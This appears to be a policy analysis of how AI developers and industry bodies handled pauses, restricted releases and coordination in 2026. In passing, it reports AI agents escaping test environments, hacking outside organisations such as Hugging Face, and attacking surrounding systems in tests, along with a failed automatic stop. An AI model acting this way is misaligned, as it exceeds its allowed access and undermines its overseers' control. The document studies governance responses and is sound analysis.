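After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then allowed projects to resume one by one under stricter controls. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: the incident, and preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached a critical level of cyber ability. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.

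The pause and the new controls were expensive. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing being monitored. Fortune (2026) reported expert estimates that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although the incident had made them more urgent. It also cited rapid progress in its own research as a cause.

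Anthropic announced a pause in some AI training on 31 August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed three incidents of its own and one the UK AI Security Institute had reported. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, put the pause at several weeks. The pause covered some training environments for unreleased models, and Anthropic used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its tests. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

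*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had proposed a way to coordinate such pauses three years earlier. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model failed would pause some of its work. Other developers would hear about the discovery and pause related work too. They would all resume only after studying the danger and putting adequate safeguards in place.

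OpenAI's conduct in August followed much of this pattern, except for the part that involves other developers. OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause on 18 August and Anthropic disclosed its own on 31 August, each after the pause had begun. Neither company said that it had stopped because the other had, or that it would resume only when the other was ready. Each company's own problems were enough to explain its pause.

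Anthropic's announcement is also the best evidence that the Forum had not organised a joint pause. Axios reported that Anthropic urged the industry to find and soon adopt a legal, checkable method for developers to coordinate their pace. Anthropic had helped found the Forum three years earlier, so it would have known if the Forum already had such a method.

### Astra and its shelved successor

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It slowed the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a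 leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos for similar reasons in April, but that model was already finished.

A model reaches OpenAI's critical threshold if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra had reached the threshold. The model had scored 100 per cent on one test of its ability to exploit known flaws. Because it might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent ones, and Astra did much better on it than the previous model.

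When OpenAI released Astra in September, it restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to others who defend computer systems. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and extra safety work had delayed the release by some weeks. This is the clearest case among the nine of a written safety rule affecting when a model was released. But OpenAI itself wrote the rule, tested the model, and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

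The Forum may have made a small contribution. OpenAI wrote that it was working with "industry partners" on a common system for rating jailbreaks as part of its preparations for Astra. This was probably the scale the Forum published in the second half of 2026, which OpenAI praised at the time. OpenAI did not say that a jailbreak's rating had changed Astra's release date or determined who received access.

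OpenAI had also tested whether models would attack the systems around them instead of doing an assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of one set of tests, and Astra never did. On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The model was much better at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

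A few days earlier OpenAI had also suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, after an automatic stop failed during an incident on 20 September. The company promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It is well documented that OpenAI's own monitoring and its researchers' concerns influenced both September decisions. Nobody has described the Partnership or the Forum as playing a part in either.

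### Anthropic's delay of pretraining

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a vast amount of text. Amodei wanted more time to protect model weights from theft and to make the models behave more reliably, and said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

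This decision therefore differs from those of the summer, when both companies were responding to something that had gone wrong. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as saying that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

Companies had scored worst on protecting model weights in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. More than three years after promising to protect its weights, it still thought it needed to do more before training a stronger model. This probably reflected both slow progress and a higher standard for more valuable weights.

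Outsiders cannot confirm the delay, as the blog *Same Song, New Ticker* argues, because they never saw the original date and will not see the training start. The best independent check is the prospectus that Anthropic filed with US regulators in October, before selling shares. In it, Anthropic had already told investors that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so the blog accepted that Anthropic had probably moved the date. Anthropic continued to launch products, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But it postponed the general release of some other advanced models, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

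Askell and colleagues' analysis suggests that the Forum might have made this delay more useful by confirming the old and new dates under a duty of confidentiality. Rivals could then have trusted that Anthropic was really waiting, and some might have been more willing to wait too. Nobody has reported such an arrangement. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that called for legislation and argued that voluntary commitments by individual companies were not enough.

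### From GPT-2 to Mythos and Astra

The restricted releases of 2026 resemble OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019. In both years a company announced a model, explained how people might misuse it, and gave the strongest version to a small group first. Some of the same people were involved. Amodei was an author of the GPT-2 paper and had joined the Partnership's board in 2017. Jack Clark, one of the OpenAI employees who spoke to Connor Leahy about his copy of GPT-2, later founded Anthropic with Amodei and others.

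The method also has a continuous history that includes the API OpenAI opened for GPT-3 in 2020. Anthropic and OpenAI could restrict Mythos and Astra to particular users in 2026 because they already kept their models on servers they controlled, mostly for commercial reasons.

The reasons for restricting access had changed, however. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because of what people might do with convincing text, and after nine months it had found no cases of misuse. In 2026 the companies had test results showing that their models could break into well-protected systems, and models had already broken into real ones. The blogger at Tech Trenches wrote that he had heard the same warnings since 2019. The comparison is a fair reason to distrust company announcements, but Hugging Face, an outside victim, reported its break-in before OpenAI mentioned it.

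A delay could also achieve more in 2026 than it had with GPT-2. Mythos and Astra find flaws in software, so the companies could give early access to people able to fix those flaws. OpenAI had given early access to GPT-2 to researchers who studied misuse, and their findings mainly helped OpenAI decide whether to publish the next version.

OpenAI traced the development of Astra's restrictions to February 2026, when it released the first model it treated as having high cyber capability. It did not present them as a continuation of 2019 practice. The companies seem to have used an existing technique for a new reason. Neither credited the Partnership's 2021 white paper.

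### No influence, or none on record

The evidence that the Forum had no influence is stronger in some cases than in others. The Forum could not have affected ChatGPT or GPT-4, because it did not yet exist. The August pauses have well-documented causes inside each company, and Anthropic's call for a pacing mechanism shows that the Forum did not coordinate the pauses. It is also reasonable to conclude that the Forum did not prevent Anthropic from weakening its pledge, whether or not another member objected in private.

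There is no public evidence that the Forum or the Partnership influenced the decisions about Mythos, Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra or the November delay, but that does not rule out influence. A member might have learned of a dangerous ability through the Forum, changed its own tests, and postponed a launch without telling anyone where the warning came from. The Forum's public descriptions of what it shares are too vague for anyone to connect an improvement to a release. The Partnership is less likely to have had hidden influence on Anthropic's recent decisions, because Anthropic is not on its current list of partners.

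The weeks before OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July would be the easiest to check. The Forum could withhold technical details and publish only the dates of any notices that members sent each other that month. Those dates would show whether OpenAI warned the other five companies before it told the public.

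## Why the bodies had little part in frontier decisions

Most leading frontier developers belonged to the Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum or both, yet OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have made their largest decisions without either body. There are seven possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions about what companies would agree to and when.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
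|---|---|
| Competition made delay costly | Companies agree on cheap practices and avoid any that give rivals time |
| No body could monitor or punish | Companies keep promises that outsiders can check and drop others |
| Members paid for the body | The body avoids subjects that threaten its members' income |
| Membership was too broad or too narrow | A broad body writes vague advice, and outsiders distrust a narrow one |
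| Drafting was too slow | Guidance appears after the releases it could have changed |
| Governments and company policies were stronger | Companies cite laws and their own policies when they hold back a model |
| Nobody designed the bodies to govern releases | The bodies carry out their founding tasks and attempt little more |

### Competition and monitoring

Competition limited what companies would agree to. They labelled synthetic media and helped write a scale for jailbreaks, neither of which delays a launch, but they never agreed on a minimum testing period. In August 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to near-weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

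Yet competition did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from announcing pauses in training that same month, after their own models had broken into other organisations' systems. Investors also seem to have tolerated Anthropic's later delay of pretraining. The company's shares rose 5 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, though one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

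Competition can explain why companies seldom delayed, but not why those that did got no visible help from a body they had founded to cooperate on safety. A company that has decided to wait wants its rivals to wait too, so competition should have made a coordinating forum more attractive to it. Anthropic did call for a way to coordinate.

Members had no way to check on each other, which may be one reason the bodies had little part in frontier decisions. The record fits this explanation fairly well. Image labels, which anyone can look for, spread. But nobody outside Anthropic could enforce its pledge to pause, and the company dropped the pledge without losing its place in the Forum.

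In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a partial remedy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. An evaluator invited by Anthropic can usefully expose a problem but can't fine the company for it.

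Some promises would be hard to check even if there were a penalty for breaking them. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, compares a limit on the speed of AI progress with the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. A data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks from the outside like one where it is answering users' questions. This is a good argument against relying on outside observation, and a fairly good one for putting evaluators inside.

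The AI cases can't show how much difference monitoring would have made, because neither the Partnership nor the Forum ever had the power to inspect its members.

### Money, membership and slow drafting

Dependence on members' money may have affected what the two bodies wrote. The Partnership criticised pretrial risk tools, which its large corporate members did not sell, and took no position on facial recognition, which some of them sold. But it also advised developers not to start by releasing a frontier model's weights openly, which was awkward for Meta. In 2025 it received almost half its revenue from philanthropy, while the Forum relied on members' fees. If dependence on members were the main reason the bodies had little influence on frontier decisions, the Partnership should have had noticeably more influence than the Forum, and there is no sign that it did.

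Another comparison is the testing group METR, which Anthropic credited with important ideas behind its first safety framework. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an American Conservative article hostile to Anthropic, reports that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Independence may have helped METR influence Anthropic, but METR also brought a specific idea while Anthropic was writing a policy, and one success does not show which mattered more.

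The membership explanation fits the two bodies' publications reasonably well. The Partnership, which had about 140 partners to satisfy, asked developers to give evaluators "sufficient" time. The Forum, which had six members, produced a jailbreak scale with four defined categories, but its biosafety threshold was also vague.

Critics did question whether a few companies should make rules for everyone. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in September 2026 to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Access Now had complained that it had too little say as a member of the Partnership. Legitimacy matters a great deal when a government is considering giving a body power over other companies, but less when OpenAI is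 deciding whether to launch its own model. OpenAI never said it had ignored the Forum because the Forum was unrepresentative.

Slow drafting explains the early cases well. The Partnership took 26 months to go from its dinner on publishing research to its white paper, and in that time OpenAI published all of GPT-2 and opened access to GPT-3. Slow drafting explains less about Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos in April 2026, because the Partnership's guidance on deploying models had been public for two and a half years by then. A general rule about testing or access does not have to be rewritten for every model. Drafting time also depends on how much the members want the result, as their quick cooperation against copying suggests.

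### Stronger venues and the original purpose

When developers explained their caution in 2026, they usually cited their own policies. OpenAI slowed and then restricted Astra under its Preparedness Framework. Governments got companies to agree to the Seoul commitments, and California required safety frameworks by law, but much government testing remained voluntary. Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute for testing before release, which Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) calls a first for a major model.

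Anthropic regards government as potentially the stronger venue. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei wrote that regulation is the most effective way to slow development because it covers companies unwilling to cooperate. Anthropic's draft federal bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the department could foresee serious harm in the near future, meaning damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. Neither the Partnership nor the Forum could do anything comparable. But the bill was a private draft, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) said divided government made the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

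The explanation that nobody designed these bodies to govern releases is largely true. Both did much of what their founders had promised, which never included control over launches, so it would be unfair to judge either as a failed regulator. But the companies chose these designs, and could have given the Forum inspectors or a procedure for joint pauses. The explanation leaves open why they did not.

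Slow drafting does not work as a general explanation, and funding looks secondary. The effects of competition and the lack of monitoring cannot be separated, because frontier developers faced both throughout. The record also does not show whether companies relied on their own policies because the forums were weak, or kept the forums weak so that they could rely on their own policies. The second is somewhat more likely because companies wrote the forums' rules, but a firmer judgment would need evidence from the people who drafted those rules.

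### Why an agreement to delay is legally risky

Antitrust law gave the founders at least one reason to keep launch decisions out of the Forum. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

Suppose two developers both plan to release a model in March. If one finds a danger and decides on its own to wait until June, that is lawful. If they agree that both will wait until June, customers lose three months of better products and the chance to switch to whichever company would have released first. A court could see this as an agreement to restrict output, which is close to fixing prices. It can infer an agreement from what executives said and did, even if the companies signed nothing.

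Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without studying their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Courts might judge a narrow safety agreement under this rule, but safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had stopped its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful.

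A developer could answer an antitrust claim by arguing that a common safety test helps customers compare products and so improves competition. This argument is weaker for a shared delay. A developer that loses to private plaintiffs can owe them three times their losses.

### What rivals may do together

US antitrust law allows considerable technical cooperation. Competitors often write product standards together, and courts are more likely to accept a standard if the process was open, the reasons were technical, and companies remained free to make their own commercial decisions. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, courts judge qualifying standards bodies by the rule of reason, and damages are limited to the actual loss if the body has notified the government. The Act does not extend that protection to participating companies. It also calls for open and balanced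 procedures, so a members-only body such as the Forum would struggle to qualify.

For information sharing, the closest model is a 2014 policy statement from the FTC and the Department of Justice. It said that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by exchanging technical details of cyber threats, as opposed to prices, costs, customers or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* applies the same distinction to AI:

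| Joint activity | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Sharing signs of an attack, weaknesses in models, or defences | Low |
| Joint testing that is reasonably necessary for safety | Fairly low |
| Writing technical standards | Depends on the process and the effect on competitors |
| Discussing the capabilities of future models | Higher, because this can reveal product plans |
| Exchanging release dates or plans for training investment | High |
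| Agreeing to slow development | Highest |

The Forum's agreement covers jailbreaks, threats and "capabilities of concern". The last category is the most legally sensitive, which may be one reason the Forum has published no example of a member warning rivals about such a capability.

A company that wants more certainty can describe its plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can issue advisory opinions. Neither exempts the plan from antitrust law. Courts may find an agency's view persuasive, but customers and state governments can still sue. Miller nevertheless argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers had more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggested.

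Scholars of AI cooperation have looked for designs that reduce the danger. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined proposed forms of cooperation mainly under European competition law, and advised developers to consider antitrust when they design an arrangement, not afterwards. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of their coordinated pause, which would raise different legal problems:

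- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries the least risk, but a developer can ignore the pressure.
- Developers sign an agreement to pause under certain conditions. This gives each more assurance about the others and is the most exposed to antitrust claims.
- Developers hire the same auditor, which tells them when a dangerous discovery calls for a pause. They share less with each other, although a court might still see an agreement behind the common auditor.
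- The law requires them to pause. They then have much less to fear from antitrust law because they are obeying a government.

### The dispute over a waiver in 2026

Officials in Washington were already discussing the question before Amodei's essay. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that his staff discussed information sharing and collaboration in AI "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier that year, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), but Congress had not enacted one by September.

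Amodei then proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Ferguson responded on 15 September. In what he said was his personal opinion, he told an audience at Georgetown University that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thought they were asking for barriers that would protect them from challengers. His worry is reasonable, because if regulation makes it expensive to enter the market and an exemption lets the leaders slow down together, they can keep their positions with less effort. Anthropic's draft bill doesn't address the concern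 about rivalry among the leaders, but it partly addresses the one about entry, since the framework behind it covers only developers with annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual research spending above $1 billion.

OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a law. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for an exemption to talk about it. Several current and former officials also doubted that companies needed one. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products.

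Part of this disagreement comes from treating discussions of safety and agreements to slow down as the same activity. Lehane was probably right that rivals may discuss jailbreaks and incidents without a waiver, but that doesn't settle whether they may agree to train more slowly. Although Amodei's phrase "safety conversations" sounds like discussion, his proposal for limits on progress requires an agreement. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described companies seeking a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, a much larger request than the one in Amodei's essay.

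On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It also cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the conduct was legally risky. It does not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

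A court might decide that executives who praised the same essay had not agreed on anything, especially since Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing advanced models that autumn. But even a weak case can make lawyers cautious, and companies have a reason to stop asking for permission if doing so becomes evidence of guilt.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because they thought the *Professional Engineers* case arguably stops agencies from weighing safety gains against lost competition. The experts' arguments are useful, but their answers are a poor measure of wider opinion because the Chamber is a business lobby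 that chose the experts and did not name them in its summary.

### How much antitrust law explains

Antitrust law probably explains why the Forum's agreement leaves out launch dates. It explains much less about why OpenAI did not tell the other members in July 2026 that its agents were escaping their test environment, since that would have been a technical warning of roughly the kind that the 2014 statement encourages. Antitrust law also does not prevent a forum from publishing how many warnings its members exchanged, or from checking whether a member followed its own safety policy.

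The companies also seem to have made little use of the help available. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who by then led the antitrust division, said any frontier laboratory that wanted a meeting would get one and that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The administration was considering updating the 2014 guidance. Law360 describes companies approaching regulators, but this may refer to other officials or a later date. Still, a company that saw antitrust law as the main obstacle to a joint pause would have had good reason to meet with Woodward's office soon after the August pauses.

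Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile negotiating a binding contract to test each other's commercial models. Each would let the other look for weaknesses through its API, and both would guarantee not to keep the other's data. This shows that rivals could cooperate quite closely within the law. Both companies belonged to the Forum but were negotiating directly with each other, and a contract carries a penalty for breach, which the Forum's guidance lacks.

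### Evidence from chemicals, nuclear power and human rights

Other industries have tried similar arrangements, with and without effective monitoring. The American chemical industry's main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with the public. The association could expel members that broke them, but it did not require outside inspections in the programme's early years.

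King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using government records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

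King and Lenox found no evidence that joining Responsible Care made companies improve faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members. This is probably because a company could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others. Companies were not randomly assigned to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Emissions records also miss some of what the programme was for, such as preventing accidents. But the study had a comparison group, which nothing in the AI record provides, and it measured conduct instead of published policies.

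The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a stronger case. The US nuclear industry founded it in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, regularly inspect and grade every plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its grade. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

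*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes how INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's private pressure became effective once the regulator had shown that it would close a plant. Safety across the industry improved after 1979, but it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because the government tightened its own rules in the same period and there were no American operators outside INPO for comparison.

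*Not Fit-for-Purpose* (MSI Integrity, 2020) reviewed 40 international multistakeholder initiatives that set standards for companies, mostly on human rights. It concluded that they were ineffective at holding companies accountable, protecting people from abuse or giving victims a remedy. Only about one in eight had representatives of affected people on its governing body. The review could not show what companies would have done without the initiatives, but it suggests that adding charities to a board, as the Partnership on AI did, does not solve the problem of enforcement.

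### Which conditions AI developers meet

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | Not required | Regular, at every plant | Partial, often at the company's invitation |
| Penalty for poor conduct | Weak | Peer pressure, insurance costs and a regulator | Mostly bad publicity |
| Regulator supporting the body | No | Yes | No |
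| Competition between members | Substantial | Limited, since most operators had local monopolies | Intense |
| Harm to all from one company's failure | Considerable | Very large | Probably growing |
| Every important company belongs | No | Yes | No |

AI developers in 2026 look much more like the chemical companies than the nuclear operators. Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but Peach Bottom suggests that inspection alone is not enough. The difference in competition is a reason not to simply copy INPO. A nuclear operator in the 1980s could admit a fault to its peers, or close a plant for repairs, without losing its customers to them, but OpenAI might lose customers to Anthropic if it did something similar.

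AI developers may be growing more like the nuclear industry in one respect. After Three Mile Island, every nuclear operator knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Amodei used similar reasoning about the Hugging Face attack, writing that every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own. Such a shared fear makes cooperation more attractive, although Responsible Care also began after a disaster.

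### The case for slow influence

Defenders of these bodies can fairly object that looking at release decisions misses their influence. Forums may work by giving people a common vocabulary, training them in the subject and introducing them to their counterparts at other companies. In an emergency, staff can then agree on a test within a week because they already understand each other's terms. Companies would not mention in a press release that a workshop three years earlier had helped. Even MSI Integrity, which strongly criticized multistakeholder initiatives over accountability, accepted that they can be valuable for learning and building trust.

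Some of the evidence fits this argument. Amodei joined the Partnership's board in 2017 and later co-founded Anthropic, which belongs to the Forum. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting through the Forum for three years when they began working together on safety, within weeks of the July incidents. Those meetings may well have made it easier to start. Institutions can also become stronger with age, as Responsible Care did when it began to require outside certification.

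Amodei's account of how good practices spread, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), leaves out forums. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious reason to credit his own company, and his story is hard to verify, but it describes a way vocabulary and habits could spread between rivals that never met in a forum.

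The July incidents were also a fair test of trust, because the Forum's members could have warned each other early and in private without a new rule or an agreement to delay. There is no public sign that they did. The cooperation that followed in August and September is better evidence for the defenders, but a public scandal had also given the companies a reason to work together. Interviews with the staff who started those talks could show whether they already knew each other through the Forum.

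## July–December 2026: The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In early December 2026 the Standards Authority for Frontier AI was still a plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. A news aggregator said in early October that it had been formally founded, but there is no sign that the companies or an established news organisation have confirmed this. On 2 December, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reviewed the results of the companies' calls for oversight since September. It covered a voluntary accord at the White House but no new standards body.

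OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the details come from The Information's anonymous sources, and the companies may have changed parts of the plan since.

### Hassabis's proposal for a testing body

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea on 14 July, calling for a US-backed organisation that would test the most powerful models before their release. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers had a recent reason to want a predictable process. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* noted that the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 a month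 earlier had shown Washington could switch off a leading model overnight.

At first, developers would share their models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". The organisation would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception and other risks from AI agents. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before developers could deploy them in the United States. The rules would apply to open and closed models from any country, but not to start-ups or academic systems.

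"Up to" 30 days sets no minimum, so a developer could submit a model on Monday, launch it on Friday and still have taken part. Testing could also run alongside other launch preparations, so taking part might not delay a release at all. That makes it easy for a company to join, but it could leave the testers with very little time.

Independent technical experts would hold most board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because Hassabis thought the organisation would need a lot of computing power and highly paid specialists. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hassabis also wanted the organisation to slow the industry if needed. Neither the Partnership on AI nor the Frontier Model Forum had that power.

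The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day. Elon Musk's support was notable because xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum, although he called the proposal only a good starting point for discussions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with the direction but wanted a different design. In a June essay he had argued for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models.

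Hassabis did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. A rule about the US market would give those who wanted American customers a reason to do so. It would do little about Chinese open-weight models, which Americans could download from a server abroad.

### How the plan lost its government backing

The White House considered a public-private body and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the draft order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have listened to Zuckerberg and Huang.

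The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections. The companies went ahead with a private body and kept FINRA as their model, although they no longer had the government supervision that FINRA depends on.

All three companies already belonged to the Forum. 李 describes the new body as an attempt to create one with more power to carry out its standards and a direct role in testing. A new body would also let the three proceed without Meta, which has a seat on the Forum's board. That would be a practical advantage, but there is no evidence that it was their reason.

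### What the Authority would do

According to the reports, the Authority would have four main tasks:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how developers should carry out the safety pledges they have already made
- accredit independent auditors

Making old pledges specific is important because vague wording has been a problem since the Partnership's first tenets. For example, almost every leading developer has promised outside testing. The Authority could define this as giving testers at least 20 working days with the final model, including a version without its safeguards. An outsider could then tell whether a company had kept its promise. These terms are illustrative, since nobody has published a draft standard.

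OpenAI said the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, and rules on incidents would help meet that need. To be useful, the rules would have to specify who must be told and by when. A rule requiring a developer to warn the owner of a breached system within 72 hours would have prohibited OpenAI's 84-day delay in telling an Australian agency about a breach.

Accreditation would give the Authority some influence over who checks the companies. A developer that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and the auditor may go easy on the developer in order to be rehired. If the Authority could withdraw accreditation from auditors that missed obvious problems, they would have a reason to be strict. This assumes the Authority is willing to embarrass the companies that fund it.

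### What the companies had not decided

The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing. Some members thought it might lack the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to supplement its tests. Two sets of tests could catch more problems, but a developer might cite whichever result suited it.

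Membership was also undecided. The Authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, but the group did not expect the first round to cover Meta or many open-source developers. Their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. This avoids burdening small developers, but it could leave out releases that can't be withdrawn. Which models are covered depends on where the Authority sets the threshold, and the three companies founding the Authority all sell closed models.

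The reports do not describe any penalty for a developer that breaks a standard. Stan notes that the planned body's enforcement powers were still undefined.

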